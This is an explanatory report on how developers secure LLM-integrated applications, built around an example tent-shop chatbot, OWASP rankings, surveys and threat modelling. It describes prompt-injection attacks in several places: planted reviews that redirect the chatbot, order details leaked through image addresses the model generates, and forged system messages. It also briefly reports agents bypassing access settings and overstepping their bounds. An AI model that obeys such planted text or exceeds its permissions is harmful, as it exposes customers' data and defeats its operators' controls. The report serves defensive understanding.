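# Security practices of developers building applications on large language models

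## How LLM applications work and what their developers have to secure

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes text as input and generates text in reply, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models on their own servers and sell access to other software teams, who build on them. An LLM-integrated application sends text to a model and uses the reply in a product feature, such as a support chatbot or an assistant that sorts incoming mail. Developers of these applications have the ordinary duties of software security, such as protecting passwords and patching libraries. They also face the less familiar problem that text their application is only supposed to process can change what the application does.

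An online shop that sells camping gear, for example, might have a support chatbot on its website. The chatbot uses the product pages and the customer reviews beneath them to answer questions, looks up orders, and notifies staff when a customer needs a person. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots of roughly this kind, which small businesses add to their sites with ready-made plugins.

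### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks whether the two-person tent can withstand heavy rain, and where their order is. The browser sends the message to a server, which assembles the model's input. The input begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to answer only questions about the shop, be polite, and pass complaints to staff. The conversation so far and the new message come after it.

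The model's training data probably included nothing about this shop's stock, so the application searches its own collection of shop pages for passages that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the input. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In this example, it retrieves the manufacturer's description of the tent and two reviews from people who have camped in it.

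The server also sends a list of tools. A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, and this chatbot has one for looking up an order and one for notifying staff. To use a tool, the model generates a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as an order number. The application's own code, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to the input. The model then generates a reply from the input, which now includes the order status, and the application displays the reply in the customer's browser. An agent is an application in which the model chooses actions like this, over one or more steps, so this chatbot is an agent. Many larger agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to external tools and data through small server programs.

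Strangers' text enters this sequence at more points than the chat box. Anyone with an account can write a review, and retrieval places it beside the manufacturer's description. The order record may contain a delivery note that a customer typed at checkout. The conversation history can also be suspect. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, doesn't retain information between requests, so the application has to store the conversation somewhere. Kaya and colleagues describe plugins that store it on a server, with the model provider, or in the visitor's browser, which sends the history back with each message. A visitor can rewrite a history kept in the browser unless the server checks it. The model's reply is also suspect, since any of this text may have influenced it.

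### Why text can act as an instruction

Attacks of this kind are much older than LLMs. According to Kaya and colleagues, they arise wherever instructions and data share one channel. In the classic case, an attacker types a command into a search field and it becomes part of a database query. Databases have a reliable defence, the parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the value separately, so the database never runs the value as a command.

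An LLM receives the system prompt, the reviews and the user's question as one sequence of tokens, with no strict separation between instructions and data. Its response to any passage depends on patterns learned in training, and no fixed rule prevents it from following instructions in certain passages. A sentence in a review that reads like an instruction may therefore act as one. Often it will not, but the developer cannot tell in advance which wording will work, and an attacker can keep trying.

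Prompt injection is text that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. Direct injection comes from the user, as when a visitor gets the tent shop's chatbot to write software for them at the shop's expense. Indirect injection arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result. For example, an attacker plants a passage in a tent review. When a customer later asks about that tent, the application retrieves the review, and the chatbot recommends a rival shop or sends staff a false alarm. The customer has done nothing unusual and may not notice the attack. Blocking abusive visitors or requiring a login helps somewhat against direct injection but hardly at all against the planted review, because the person chatting is not the attacker.

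Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. A jailbreaker tries to bypass the model provider's safeguards. Prompt injection also involves an application developer, whose purposes are narrower than the provider's, and Kaya and colleagues point out that the injected instruction can look benign. For example, writing code is a normal use of a model and is wrong only in a shop's chatbot that is supposed to talk about tents, so the provider's general safety training gives the shop little protection against a request for code.

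Providers try to defend against injection by using message roles, which are labels (system, user, assistant or tool) that indicate who a piece of text comes from and how much authority it has. They train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy in which system messages have the most authority, while user messages, tool results and retrieved content have less. If a review arrives under the tool role and contains an instruction to disregard the shop's rules, the model should follow the system prompt instead.

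This only works if the application assigns the right role to each piece of text. A developer who pastes retrieved reviews into the system prompt gives them the same authority as the shop's own instructions, and a server that accepts the conversation history from the browser unchecked lets a visitor forge a system message. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, injected prompts triggered forbidden tasks in 25–100% of cases when the application broke the role boundaries and in 0–25% when it kept them. Injections can still succeed when the boundaries are kept, as expected, because models are only trained to respect roles and no separate mechanism enforces them. Roles also don't determine what a user is allowed to access. A request for somebody else's order arrives under the same user role as a request for one's own, and only the order system can check whose order it is.

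### Four practices

The shop's developers first need to recognise prompt injection, which means knowing which of their application's inputs strangers can write and what could happen if the model treats those inputs as instructions. In the shop's case, strangers can write reviews as well as chat messages. A team that recognises this might keep reviews out of the retrieval store, or pass them to the model under a low-authority role, and would test some hostile reviews before launch. These measures don't guarantee safety. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, recommends assuming that the model's instruction boundary will eventually fail and limiting what the model may do and what its output can reach, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

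Output validation means checking or escaping model output before a browser, database, shell or other program acts on it. Anyone who can influence the prompt can also influence the output, so OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user. If the page inserts the chatbot's answer as raw HTML, a script in the answer will run in the customer's session, so the application should encode the answer to make the browser show it as text. The application should also check the order number's format and pass it to the database as a parameter. The notification appears on a staff member's screen, where a script would run with staff access.

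Parameterised queries protect only the values in a query, so they do not help if the developer lets the model write the whole query. OWASP gives the example of a chat feature that turns requests into database commands, and a user who asks it to delete every table. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial Intelligence Insecure Output Handling* advises against executing such queries directly. Escaping also does not catch false statements. If the chatbot promises a refund that the shop does not offer, the sentence is harmless to the browser and reaches the customer.

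Restricting tools guards against excessive agency, which means giving the model more tools, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* treats these as separate root causes, and each could affect the tent shop. A ready-made order tool may be able to cancel orders and change addresses when the chatbot only needs to read orders. The tool may also connect to the database through an account that can see every customer's orders. OWASP recommends acting with the identity and minimum rights of the particular user, and letting the order system, not the model, decide whether a request is allowed. If the shop later lets the chatbot issue refunds, it needs an approval step, where a person must agree before the application carries out the action. For tools that run code, developers can add a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can reach.

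Such limits are useful even without an attack, because a model can also call the wrong tool by mistake, which OWASP lists among the triggers of harm. Its guidance treats logging and rate limits as weaker measures that reduce the damage but do not prevent it. Google's guidance for app makers, Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, also attributes the problem to actions whose scope is too broad and poorly controlled.

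Threat modelling means working out from a system's design who could attack it, where and how, in order to choose defences. For the chatbot, the team would draw the path of the request, mark each arrow that carries strangers' text, and follow those arrows to the tools. This can expose combinations that nobody sees when looking at one part at a time. Reviews seem harmless in a chatbot that only answers questions, and so does an order lookup for a logged-in customer. Together, they put a reviewer's text in the same conversation as another person's order details. If the notification tool accepts any recipient, or the chat window loads images from any address the model generates, those details can reach the reviewer. It is better to find this out before release, when restricting the tool to a fixed recipient is a small design change, than to have to withdraw a feature that people use.

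### Who the developer is

Several parties contribute to the tent shop's chatbot. The model provider trains the model, including its instruction hierarchy. A framework developer writes the library that connects prompts, retrieval and tools. A plugin maker packages these into a product. The site owner installs it, writes the system prompt, chooses which pages to index and turns on tools, often without writing code. A larger shop might instead have its own application team build the chatbot with a framework.

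Kaya and colleagues describe two kinds of plugin. Some run on the website's server and use a key supplied by the site owner, and the model provider bills for the key's use. Others route every message through the plugin company's servers. For a periodic fee, that company manages the keys and gives the site owner a dashboard.

Responsibility for each security problem should probably go to whoever can fix it. Only the provider can change how the model responds to roles. The plugin maker decides which role to give retrieved text and whether the server checks the conversation history, and a site owner using a dashboard may be unable to see either choice. But the site owner knows that the indexed pages include reviews, which the plugin maker may never have considered. Each party can easily assume that another has handled the problem. This division of responsibility also limits what research on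 "developers" can show. An unsafe chatbot on a shop's website does not show that the shop's owner was careless, and a study of public code will include framework authors and application teams but miss nearly everyone who configures a product through a dashboard.

### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

Practitioners and researchers take much of their vocabulary for these risks from the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list that volunteers have compiled since 2023. A month into the project, it had over 370 members, more than 100 of them active (OWASP, 2023). For the 2025 edition, contributors brainstormed, voted and drew on feedback from working professionals (OWASP, 2024). That edition added an entry on the data stores behind RAG. It also added system prompt leakage, because many developers had wrongly assumed that their prompts would stay secret.

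The ranking was therefore based on experts' collective judgement, not on counts of how often things go wrong. OWASP describes the project as industry-neutral, but security companies sponsor it, and at least one sponsor, PromptArmor, has contributed material to the list. This is a reason for some caution about the order of the entries, but less about the categories themselves.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) defines each 2025 category in one line. This report condenses those definitions and adds the 2026 positions from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

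| 2025 category | Meaning | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour beyond intended controls | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential or personal data gets out | 2 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or software dependencies | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Malicious changes to training or embedding data | 4 | 5 |
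| Improper output handling | Use of model output without validation | 5 | 10 |
| Excessive agency | Too much autonomy or permission | 6 | 3 |
| System prompt leakage | Exposure of sensitive instructions or data in the system prompt | 7 | 8 (as "hidden context exposure") |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical indexes that retrieval commonly uses | 8 | 9 |
| Misinformation | False output that looks credible | 9 | 7 |
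| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts resources or money | 10 | 6 |

Three of the four practices correspond closely to entries on this list. The fourth, threat modelling, has no entry because it is a way of finding such risks. A team can use the list as a checklist for threat modelling, though methods designed for older software may miss some categories. References to entry numbers need to include the year because the numbering changes. "LLM03" was supply chain in 2025 and is now excessive agency.

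The August 2026 edition changed the ranking method as well as the order. Hundreds of experts contributed, and the project tested their judgement against thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the web-security vendor Invicti, 6,639 of the 7,714 incidents had enough information to classify, and the ranking gave the incidents a weight of one quarter and the vote three quarters. Cyber Security News reports the same figures. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the expert vote and the incident data agree most clearly on excessive agency, which climbed the most among the top entries. Invicti reports that voters placed misinformation near the bottom, while the incident data placed it near the top.

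Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth place to tenth, even though OWASP widened the entry to cover chat windows that automatically load outside content named in the model's output. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks being more urgent, which seems fair because the ranking is relative, and a chatbot that inserts raw HTML into a page is as dangerous as before. OWASP also distinguished this list, which treats the model as a component of an application, from a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications from December 2025, which treats it as an actor with tools and memory.

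Prompt injection kept first place because of the vote. On incidents alone, it would have dropped out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The incident counts cannot establish this, because they could also be low as a result of poor recording. Public vulnerability databases consist largely of security advisories, which are notices of a flaw in a particular software package. Advisories classify the flaw by its type in a standard catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Shifat and colleagues found that the advisories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, have no field to show that a model played a part. A planted review that misled one shop's chatbot would probably never become an entry. Telling good defence from poor recording requires evidence about the development teams themselves.

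## Surveys and interviews: what development teams say they do

Through surveys and interviews, researchers can ask how teams defend private applications that outsiders cannot inspect, and why they chose one control over another. The answers depend on memory and candour. A team may describe a restriction that it built badly, or may not mention one because the interviewer didn't ask.

### Agents already in use

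*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that already had users. Between April and November 2025, the researchers conducted 20 interview-based case studies and an online survey. They work at Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Companies including Amazon, Google and IBM supported the work with gifts.

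The researchers began by interviewing teams they knew at large technology companies, then widened the sample to start-ups and other sectors. Fourteen of the systems were in production and six were in a final pilot. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes and followed an outline of 11 topics. The outline listed security as one of several requirements to ask about, along with confidentiality, regulation and latency, and included it again in a late question about who suffers when the system fails. None of the 11 topics dealt specifically with attacks.

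Pan and colleagues advertised their 47-question survey from late July to late October 2025 at a Berkeley summit on agents, a practitioners' meetup and an online course, and on social networks. They received 306 valid responses, but their main results use only the 86 that concerned a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, and many people skipped many of them. Sixty people answered the question about how many steps an agent takes on its own, 31 answered the question about evaluation, and 29 ranked their challenges, so each person's ranking shifts a percentage by more than three points.

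The best-known result is that reliability is the main obstacle. Respondents ranked five broad categories of challenge, and 38% (11 of 29) put "core technical performance" first, which covers reliability, scaling and speed. "Compliance and user trust" came first for 17% and "transparency and governance" for 3%. Respondents didn't rank security on its own, because Pan and colleagues placed security against manipulation under "system integration and validation", together with testing and connecting to old systems, and put privacy under compliance. The ranking therefore doesn't really support their conclusion that security is a secondary concern.

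The interviews are better evidence on this point. Teams said that they currently put quality and correctness ahead of security, and they regarded security as something the design of the system already provided, for instance because the agent could only read data. Security did affect some choices openly. In five cases, integrating the agent with older systems under existing security and compliance requirements limited what it could do or where the team could deploy it. Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their agents in-house with direct calls to a model, partly because some companies prohibit certain outside libraries. (Studies of public code will miss most systems of this kind.)

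Deployed agents have little freedom. In the survey, 68% of agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% run fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, engineers had fixed the order of tasks in advance. An agent that handles insurance approvals, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model makes choices only within each task. Interviewees attributed the step limits to the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the model's planning, and latency, none of which concerns an attacker.

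Seventy-four per cent of respondents (23 of 31) have experts, operators or users judge whether outputs are correct. Pan and colleagues say teams depend primarily on this method, which slightly overstates the result because respondents could tick several methods. About half use a second model as a judge, and 42% use fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge also had people review outputs. In some of these teams, the judge gave each reply a confidence score, and the team sent experts the low-confidence replies and a random sample of the rest.

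Several interviewees said that they release agents to employees first, because mistakes do less harm inside the company and colleagues can step in. Of 67 surveyed systems, 52% mainly serve employees and 40% mainly serve outside customers. In the interview sample, by contrast, 15 of 20 systems serve other companies. Agents released internally can still handle sensitive data. Of the 29 respondents who described their data sources, 69% said that their agent retrieves confidential or sensitive information, and 66% said that it takes live input from users.

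Teams relied on contracts for privacy. A team working with medical records had its model provider agree not to train on them. Such an agreement limits what the provider can do, but it doesn't prevent a stranger's text from getting the agent to reveal a record.

### The restrictions that teams described

In an appendix on security, Pan and colleagues set out four ways in which the interviewed teams restrict their agents.

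Six teams limit their agents to read operations. One of these agents investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and engineers carry out the parts they accept. Three teams keep the agent in a sandbox or a simulated environment, away from live systems. One of these agents migrates old code to a new version. It edits and tests a mirrored copy of the code, and the changes reach the real code only after they pass software checks.

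One team wrote wrapper functions around its production tools. Its agent can call only the wrappers, which hide how the real functions work. Another team uses role-based access control to give its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This team was not satisfied with the result, reporting that the agent can get around the access settings when the tools or documents it uses have conflicting permissions.

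These counts add up to eleven, so at least nine of the 20 teams described none of the four restrictions. Those teams may have had other controls, or the subject may not have come up in the conversation. Outward-facing systems had some further limits, such as retrieval only from a preselected set of documents and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

Teams also restrict agents through the prompt. Most of the surveyed systems have short system prompts, but 12% (of 33) have prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. Interviewees said prompts grow as teams add guardrails, exceptions and policies, especially for agents that clients use. Guardrails in a prompt influence the model, but nothing enforces them.

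### Whether limits built for reliability stop an attack

The interviewed teams largely treated security as a by-product of a controlled design. This is partly right, since a tool that cannot delete a record will not delete it by mistake or under attack. But a model's accidental errors vary widely, and most of them are of no use to anyone. An attacker can choose which error to cause and keep looking until they find one that the limits don't prevent.

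Suppose again that an attacker has planted a passage in a tent review, and that a logged-in customer asks the tent shop's chatbot about the tent and about an order.

If the order tool is read-only, nothing in the passage can make the chatbot cancel the order or redirect the parcel. But stealing information requires only reading, so if the chat window loads images from any address, the customer's order details can still leak inside an image address that the model generates. A read-only chatbot can also recommend a rival shop. The shop may also be wrong to call its chatbot read-only, because notifying staff is a kind of write operation.

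Teams adopt a fixed sequence of tasks to make agents predictable, but it could also protect the shop much better. The application could sort messages into product questions and order questions. The model would get the reviews without the order tool for product questions, and the order tool without the reviews for order questions. It would then never receive the planted passage together with an order record, provided that the application also keeps the earlier conversation separate. A sequence that sends every message through retrieval and then order lookup would be just as predictable, but it would bring the passage and the order together every time.

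Limiting the number of steps does little to prevent this attack. The chatbot needs about three steps to search the reviews, look up the order and reply, and the attack needs no more than that. A limit of ten would help if the tool could read all customers' orders and the passage caused the model to go through them one by one.

How much a wrapper protects depends on what it accepts and returns. A wrapper that takes an order number and returns only a delivery date leaves little to steal, while one that accepts a free-form database query and passes it on protects almost nothing, even though it hides the database's inner workings from the model.

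Role-based access stops a dishonest customer from getting another customer's order. The planted review is harder to deal with because it takes effect in the victim's session, with the victim's rights, so it can reach the victim's order but no one else's.

A sandbox has no obvious role in the shop, since the chatbot runs no code and has to work with the live order system. Even for the code-migration agent, the sandbox offers no protection once the code leaves it. Tests check whether the migrated program still works, so a change that also sends data to an outside server could pass them.

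Human evaluation would catch many of the chatbot's ordinary failings. Before launch, staff who know the tents can read a sample of answers and spot a false claim about waterproofing, but the hostile review may not exist yet. After launch, the chatbot replies to customers immediately, so any human check comes later. A reviewer who sees only the rendered conversation may not notice an image address containing order details. A second model that judges the replies may have to read the same planted passage, which could influence its judgement too.

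Releasing the chatbot to employees first removes hostile customers from the chat but leaves the reviews in place. A staff version would probably have access to every order, so indirect injection could do more harm in the internal release than in the public one.

Limits help against an attacker only if they hold for every output the model could generate. Two examples are a permission check in the order system and the lack of a delete function. Sampling and step counts rely on errors being rare or slow to accumulate, which is a reasonable assumption for accidents. Pan and colleagues recorded which kinds of limits teams use but did not attack the systems or inspect their code, so their study cannot show how many of the limits hold for every output. They are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up.

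### Larger surveys and their sponsors

Companies that sell to developers run much larger surveys that give less detail on each system. LangChain makes two widely used frameworks for building agents and sells LangSmith, a product for monitoring and evaluating agents. It published two surveys of people interested in agents, *State of AI Agents* (2024) and *State of Agent Engineering*. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, covered agents in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), and in a shorter poll reported in *Agents on a leash* (2026).

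| Survey | Answers | Who answered | What it asked that bears on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, 2024 | Over 1,300 | Engineers, product managers and executives, 60% in technology, 51% at firms with under 100 people | "What kind of tool permissions does your agent have?" |
| LangChain, November–December 2025 | 1,340 | A similar mix, 63% in technology, 49% at firms with under 100 people | The biggest barrier to putting agents into production |
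| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 28,930 to this question | Developers, whether or not they used agents | Agreement with "I have concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents" |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | 1,100 in all | Developers and other professionals | Whether they let agents act unsupervised, and whether security is a barrier to using them |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | 14,304 to this question | Developers and other technologists | How far they trust the output of AI tools or agents |

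Only the 2024 LangChain survey asked directly about the tools agents may use. Very few respondents let their agents read, write and delete freely. Most teams either gave the agent read-only permissions or required a person to approve more significant actions, such as writing and deleting. Companies with over 2,000 employees tended to favour read-only access, while those with under 100 focused on tracing (recording what the agent did at each step). Among respondents with controls on agents in production, 51% of those at technology companies used two or more control methods, compared with 39% of those at other companies.

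This fits what Pan and colleagues heard in interviews a year later, and it suggests that restricting tools was already normal among agent developers. But only 51% of LangChain's respondents worked with agents in production, so some of the others may have been describing prototypes. Respondents also chose a general description of their agents' permissions, so "read-only" could describe an agent that can read one customer's order or one that can read the whole customer database.

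By late 2025, 89% of the organisations in LangChain's second survey had some way of observing their agents' behaviour, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. The resulting records help a team work out what happened after an attack but rarely prevent one. Fewer organisations (52%) tested their agents on prepared examples before release, and 23% of those with agents in production ran no evaluations. LangChain did not report how many of the test sets contained hostile input. Testing a shop's chatbot only on ordinary customer questions would measure the quality of its answers, but not how it handles reviews planted by an attacker.

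Quality was the most common barrier to production in LangChain's survey, named by about a third of respondents, followed by slow responses at 20%. In companies with over 2,000 employees, security came second at 24.9%, but those companies supplied only 18% of the sample, so the figure represents about 60 people. Docker's *What's holding back AI agents?* ranks security as the main obstacle to expanding the use of agents. Docker sells software for isolating programs from one another, while LangChain sells software for measuring quality, so each company's survey ranked first a problem that its own products address. The rankings may differ because of the companies' customers or the wording of their questions, but the match with their products is a reason not to rely on either ranking.

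When few teams call security a barrier, the result is also hard to interpret, because the other teams may never have heard of prompt injection or may be satisfied with how they have dealt with it.

Stack Overflow's much-quoted figure has a similar weakness. In its 2025 survey, 81% of respondents agreed that they were concerned about data security and privacy when using agents, 56% of them strongly. Only 31% used agents at work, so most of those who expressed concern cannot have been using them at work, let alone building them. Many may have been thinking of their employer's code ending up with a model provider, which is a real worry but has little to do with injection.

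In the same survey, 2,689 people who use or develop agents named the tools they had used to observe, monitor or secure agents. General monitoring software was the most common: 43% had used the combination of Grafana and Prometheus, and 32% had used the error tracker Sentry. Snyk, which scans code and its dependencies for known flaws, had been used by 18%. The two tools most obviously meant to counter attacks on AI systems, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and Protect AI, had about 5% each. Few developers seem to have bought or installed specialised defences, but they may have built their own, and narrow permissions and parameterised queries require no product.

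Agent use had risen rapidly by the April 2026 poll, to 59% of respondents. Sixty per cent blocked agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% rarely or never let them run entirely on their own. These answers mostly concern coding assistants that the respondents use themselves, such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. The share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier had fallen to 44%, from 56% a year earlier, but the fall is hard to interpret because the 2026 poll was far smaller and had a higher proportion of agent users. The 44% figure is also hard to reconcile with the breakdown by job that Stack Overflow published with the poll, in which between 12% and 30% "definitely" agreed in each of the five jobs shown.

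In the full 2026 survey, 48% of respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and 7% said they trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow reports that 87% now have some level of trust, up from 31% a year earlier. Much of that increase may come from the new wording, because the 2025 question offered a scale from high trust to high distrust, while the 2026 options included several kinds of conditional trust. Our World in Data, which republishes some of these results, notes that Stack Overflow also changed its question about using AI tools in 2026. It warns that respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

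Developers who prefer verifiable output when they use a model may not think to validate output in the products they build. A programmer who reads generated code before running it is doing a kind of output validation. Nobody reads the shop's chatbot output before it reaches the customer's browser, so someone has to write the check into the application.

### How developers weigh attacks

The figures so far don't measure how many builders recognise prompt injection. Interviews on privacy provide some indirect evidence of how developers think about attackers. *We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 25 AI developers in Europe, held between June and August 2024. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems and 11 on integrating AI features, so the group overlaps only partly with the builders of LLM applications. The researchers, from the Technical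 University of Munich and Google, recruited 17 participants by approaching over 150 people on LinkedIn and found the other eight through personal contacts.

Participants first described the privacy risks they saw, then ranked five categories by how urgently each needed attention. Their rankings differed widely. Poor data management, leaks of memorised training data, and misuse through harmful applications such as deepfakes each came first for seven people. Adversarial inference and inversion, in which an attacker queries a model to work out what was in its training data, came first for one. It ranked last on average, but only narrowly, with a mean rank of 3.28 out of 5 compared with 2.72 for misuse.

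This ranking had no separate category for prompt injection, so it doesn't show where participants would have placed it. Several participants considered adversarial attacks less urgent because they are rare and take skill. One added that, in their experience, such attacks were not a big issue in controlled environments, unlike in public systems. Some thought accidental harm was worse than deliberate harm, and some ranked a risk higher after a recent incident.

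Most of this reasoning would mislead a team that applied it to prompt injection. Inverting a model takes technical expertise, but anyone with an account and some patience can plant a passage in a tent review. An internal system is a controlled environment only if all the text it retrieves comes from inside the organization. A team that waits for a well-known incident may wait a long time if no public database records attacks on single shops. It is unknown whether the participants would have reasoned this way about injection, though two of them named unpredictable prompts among the hardest risks to address.

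Klymenko and colleagues showed participants a list of technical and organisational measures. The participants had heard of most of them but, apart from a few methods such as anonymisation, had put little into practice. Their reasons for feeling unready for future risks included unpredictable users and unclear regulation. The researchers had sent out the interview guide in advance, so participants may have seemed better informed than they were.

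An earlier survey of machine-learning practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues, which Klymenko and colleagues discuss, found low awareness of security and privacy risks. The later interviews suggest that adoption is now a bigger problem than awareness, at least in this highly educated group, where 13 of the 25 interviewees had a doctorate.

### What happens to an approval request

Approval steps recur throughout these answers, including in LangChain's tool permissions and the limits on outward-facing agents that Pan and colleagues describe. How well an approval step works depends on the attention of the person approving. Some evidence on this comes from software practitioners in a different role, as users of agents built by other companies. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 about coding agents such as Claude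 Code and Codex. They then surveyed 115 practitioners to see whether the patterns held, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests.

Forty-eight percent said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend not to notice or admit this. One interviewee described careful reading as exhausting, and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

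Seventy-seven per cent of respondents look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so for unexpected requests. Sixty-two per cent would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator rights. This may suggest that an approval step works best when it is rare and reserved for actions with serious consequences.

Almost all respondents (98%) said they were more willing to grant read-only requests. That is sensible for preventing damage, but it leaves an opening for prompt injection, because hostile text enters the model's input through reading. A request to open a web page looks harmless, and the person approving it usually doesn't know what the page contains.

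Users may also overestimate their grasp of what they are approving. In the survey, 73% of respondents believed they fully understood their agent's behaviour, yet 63% had doubts about whether it did what it claimed. In the interviews, where people had to explain themselves, almost half described only partial understanding or none.

Salerno and colleagues cite two further results consistent with this. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts, which is weak evidence on its own because most requests may deserve approval. The more troubling result comes from an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer such actions than case-by-case approval or automated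 review by a model.

These people were deciding about actions on their own behalf, and those in the study by Salerno and colleagues were programmers who could, in principle, read the command. If the tent shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, the staff member who approves them will probably have less information. The request may show only a name, an amount and the chatbot's explanation for the refund. If a hostile passage prompted the request, it could also have shaped the explanation. To judge the refund properly, the staff member would need the order record, taken directly from the order system.

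## Threat modelling before release: case studies from companies

Most of the limits Pan and colleagues heard about in interviews came from efforts to make agents reliable. Threat modelling instead starts by considering an attacker. The most detailed evidence on how threat modelling works for LLM features comes from case studies, in which researchers apply a method to a particular system. A case study can show which threats a method identifies and which it misses, but not how many teams use such a method.

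### The procedure, applied to the tent shop

Microsoft introduced threat modelling to its designers and programmers after early struggles with the security of its products, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025). Microsoft's list of threat categories, STRIDE, is still the usual starting point. In IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, which drew on over 60 organisations, 88% of respondents used STRIDE, mostly mixed with elements of other methods.

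Threat modelling usually happens in a meeting. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends inviting the engineers who build and test the system, product owners, security analysts, and people who are good at violating a system's assumptions. If the meeting needs more than two hours, the group should split the system into parts and model them separately.

The group first draws a data flow diagram, which has four types of element. External entities are people and outside systems, processes are pieces of code, and data stores hold information. Data flows are the arrows connecting the other three. In the tent shop's diagram, customers, reviewers, staff and the model provider are external entities. Retrieval, prompt assembly and the order lookup are processes, and the page index, the orders and the conversation history are data stores.

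Next, the group marks trust boundaries, which Microsoft's *Understand threat modeling* describes as places where privilege levels change. One boundary lies between the customer's browser and the shop's server, and another between the server and the model provider. An arrow that crosses a boundary deserves particular attention, because the code receiving the data can't rely on the sender.

The group then goes through the diagram with the six STRIDE categories. The meanings below follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*.

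| Letter | Threat | Meaning | Example in the tent shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | A visitor logs in with another customer's password |
| T | Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | A visitor rewrites a conversation history kept in the browser |
| R | Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | A customer denies sending a message, and the shop has no log |
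| I | Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | The order tool returns a stranger's address |
| D | Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Someone sends huge messages until the chatbot stops responding |
| E | Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | A visitor gets the order tool to run with staff rights |

In the STRIDE-per-element variant, the group takes one element at a time and considers the threats that apply to its type, such as information disclosure for a data store. Microsoft used to ask its engineers to brainstorm from the diagram, but found that a chart of threats worked much better.

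The group cannot fix everything before release, so it ranks the threats. DREAD scores each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. *Threat Modelling and Risk Analysis for Large Language Model (LLM)-Powered Applications* (Tete, 2024) combined DREAD with STRIDE in an early framework for LLM applications. Microsoft rates vulnerabilities in AI systems by their impact and by what the victim has to do. An injection that steals another user's data is critical if it needs no action from that user, and important if it needs a click or more. In the tent shop, a leak of order details through an automatically loaded image would therefore probably rank above a leak that happens only when the customer follows a link.

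Finally, the group assigns a fix to each threat it has decided to deal with. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* lists fixes by type of application. For agents with tools, these include narrow permissions and a confirmation before high-risk actions. Someone also has to check later that the fixes exist and work.

### What an LLM adds to the diagram

Suppose the planted review causes the chatbot to leak a customer's order details. The reviewer posted it under their own name and with permission, so there was no spoofing and, in the ordinary sense, no tampering. The order tool also checked the customer's identity correctly. The result is information disclosure, and an analyst who knows about prompt injection could also call it elevation of privilege, because the review triggered an action with the customer's access. The threat fits STRIDE's categories, but none of them would lead a team to think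 of it.

Trust boundaries can also mislead. A shop that removes scripts from reviews when customers submit them may reasonably treat the stored reviews as clean. They are clean enough for a web page, but a sentence that is harmless there can still act as an instruction once the application puts it in a prompt. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a case study of a healthcare system, divides the system into eight trust zones and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. That assumption is workable there because the code that coordinates requests and the interaction with the model are in separate zones. If the tent shop drew its whole server as one zone, the arrow from the review index to the prompt would cross no boundary, and the group would probably skip it.

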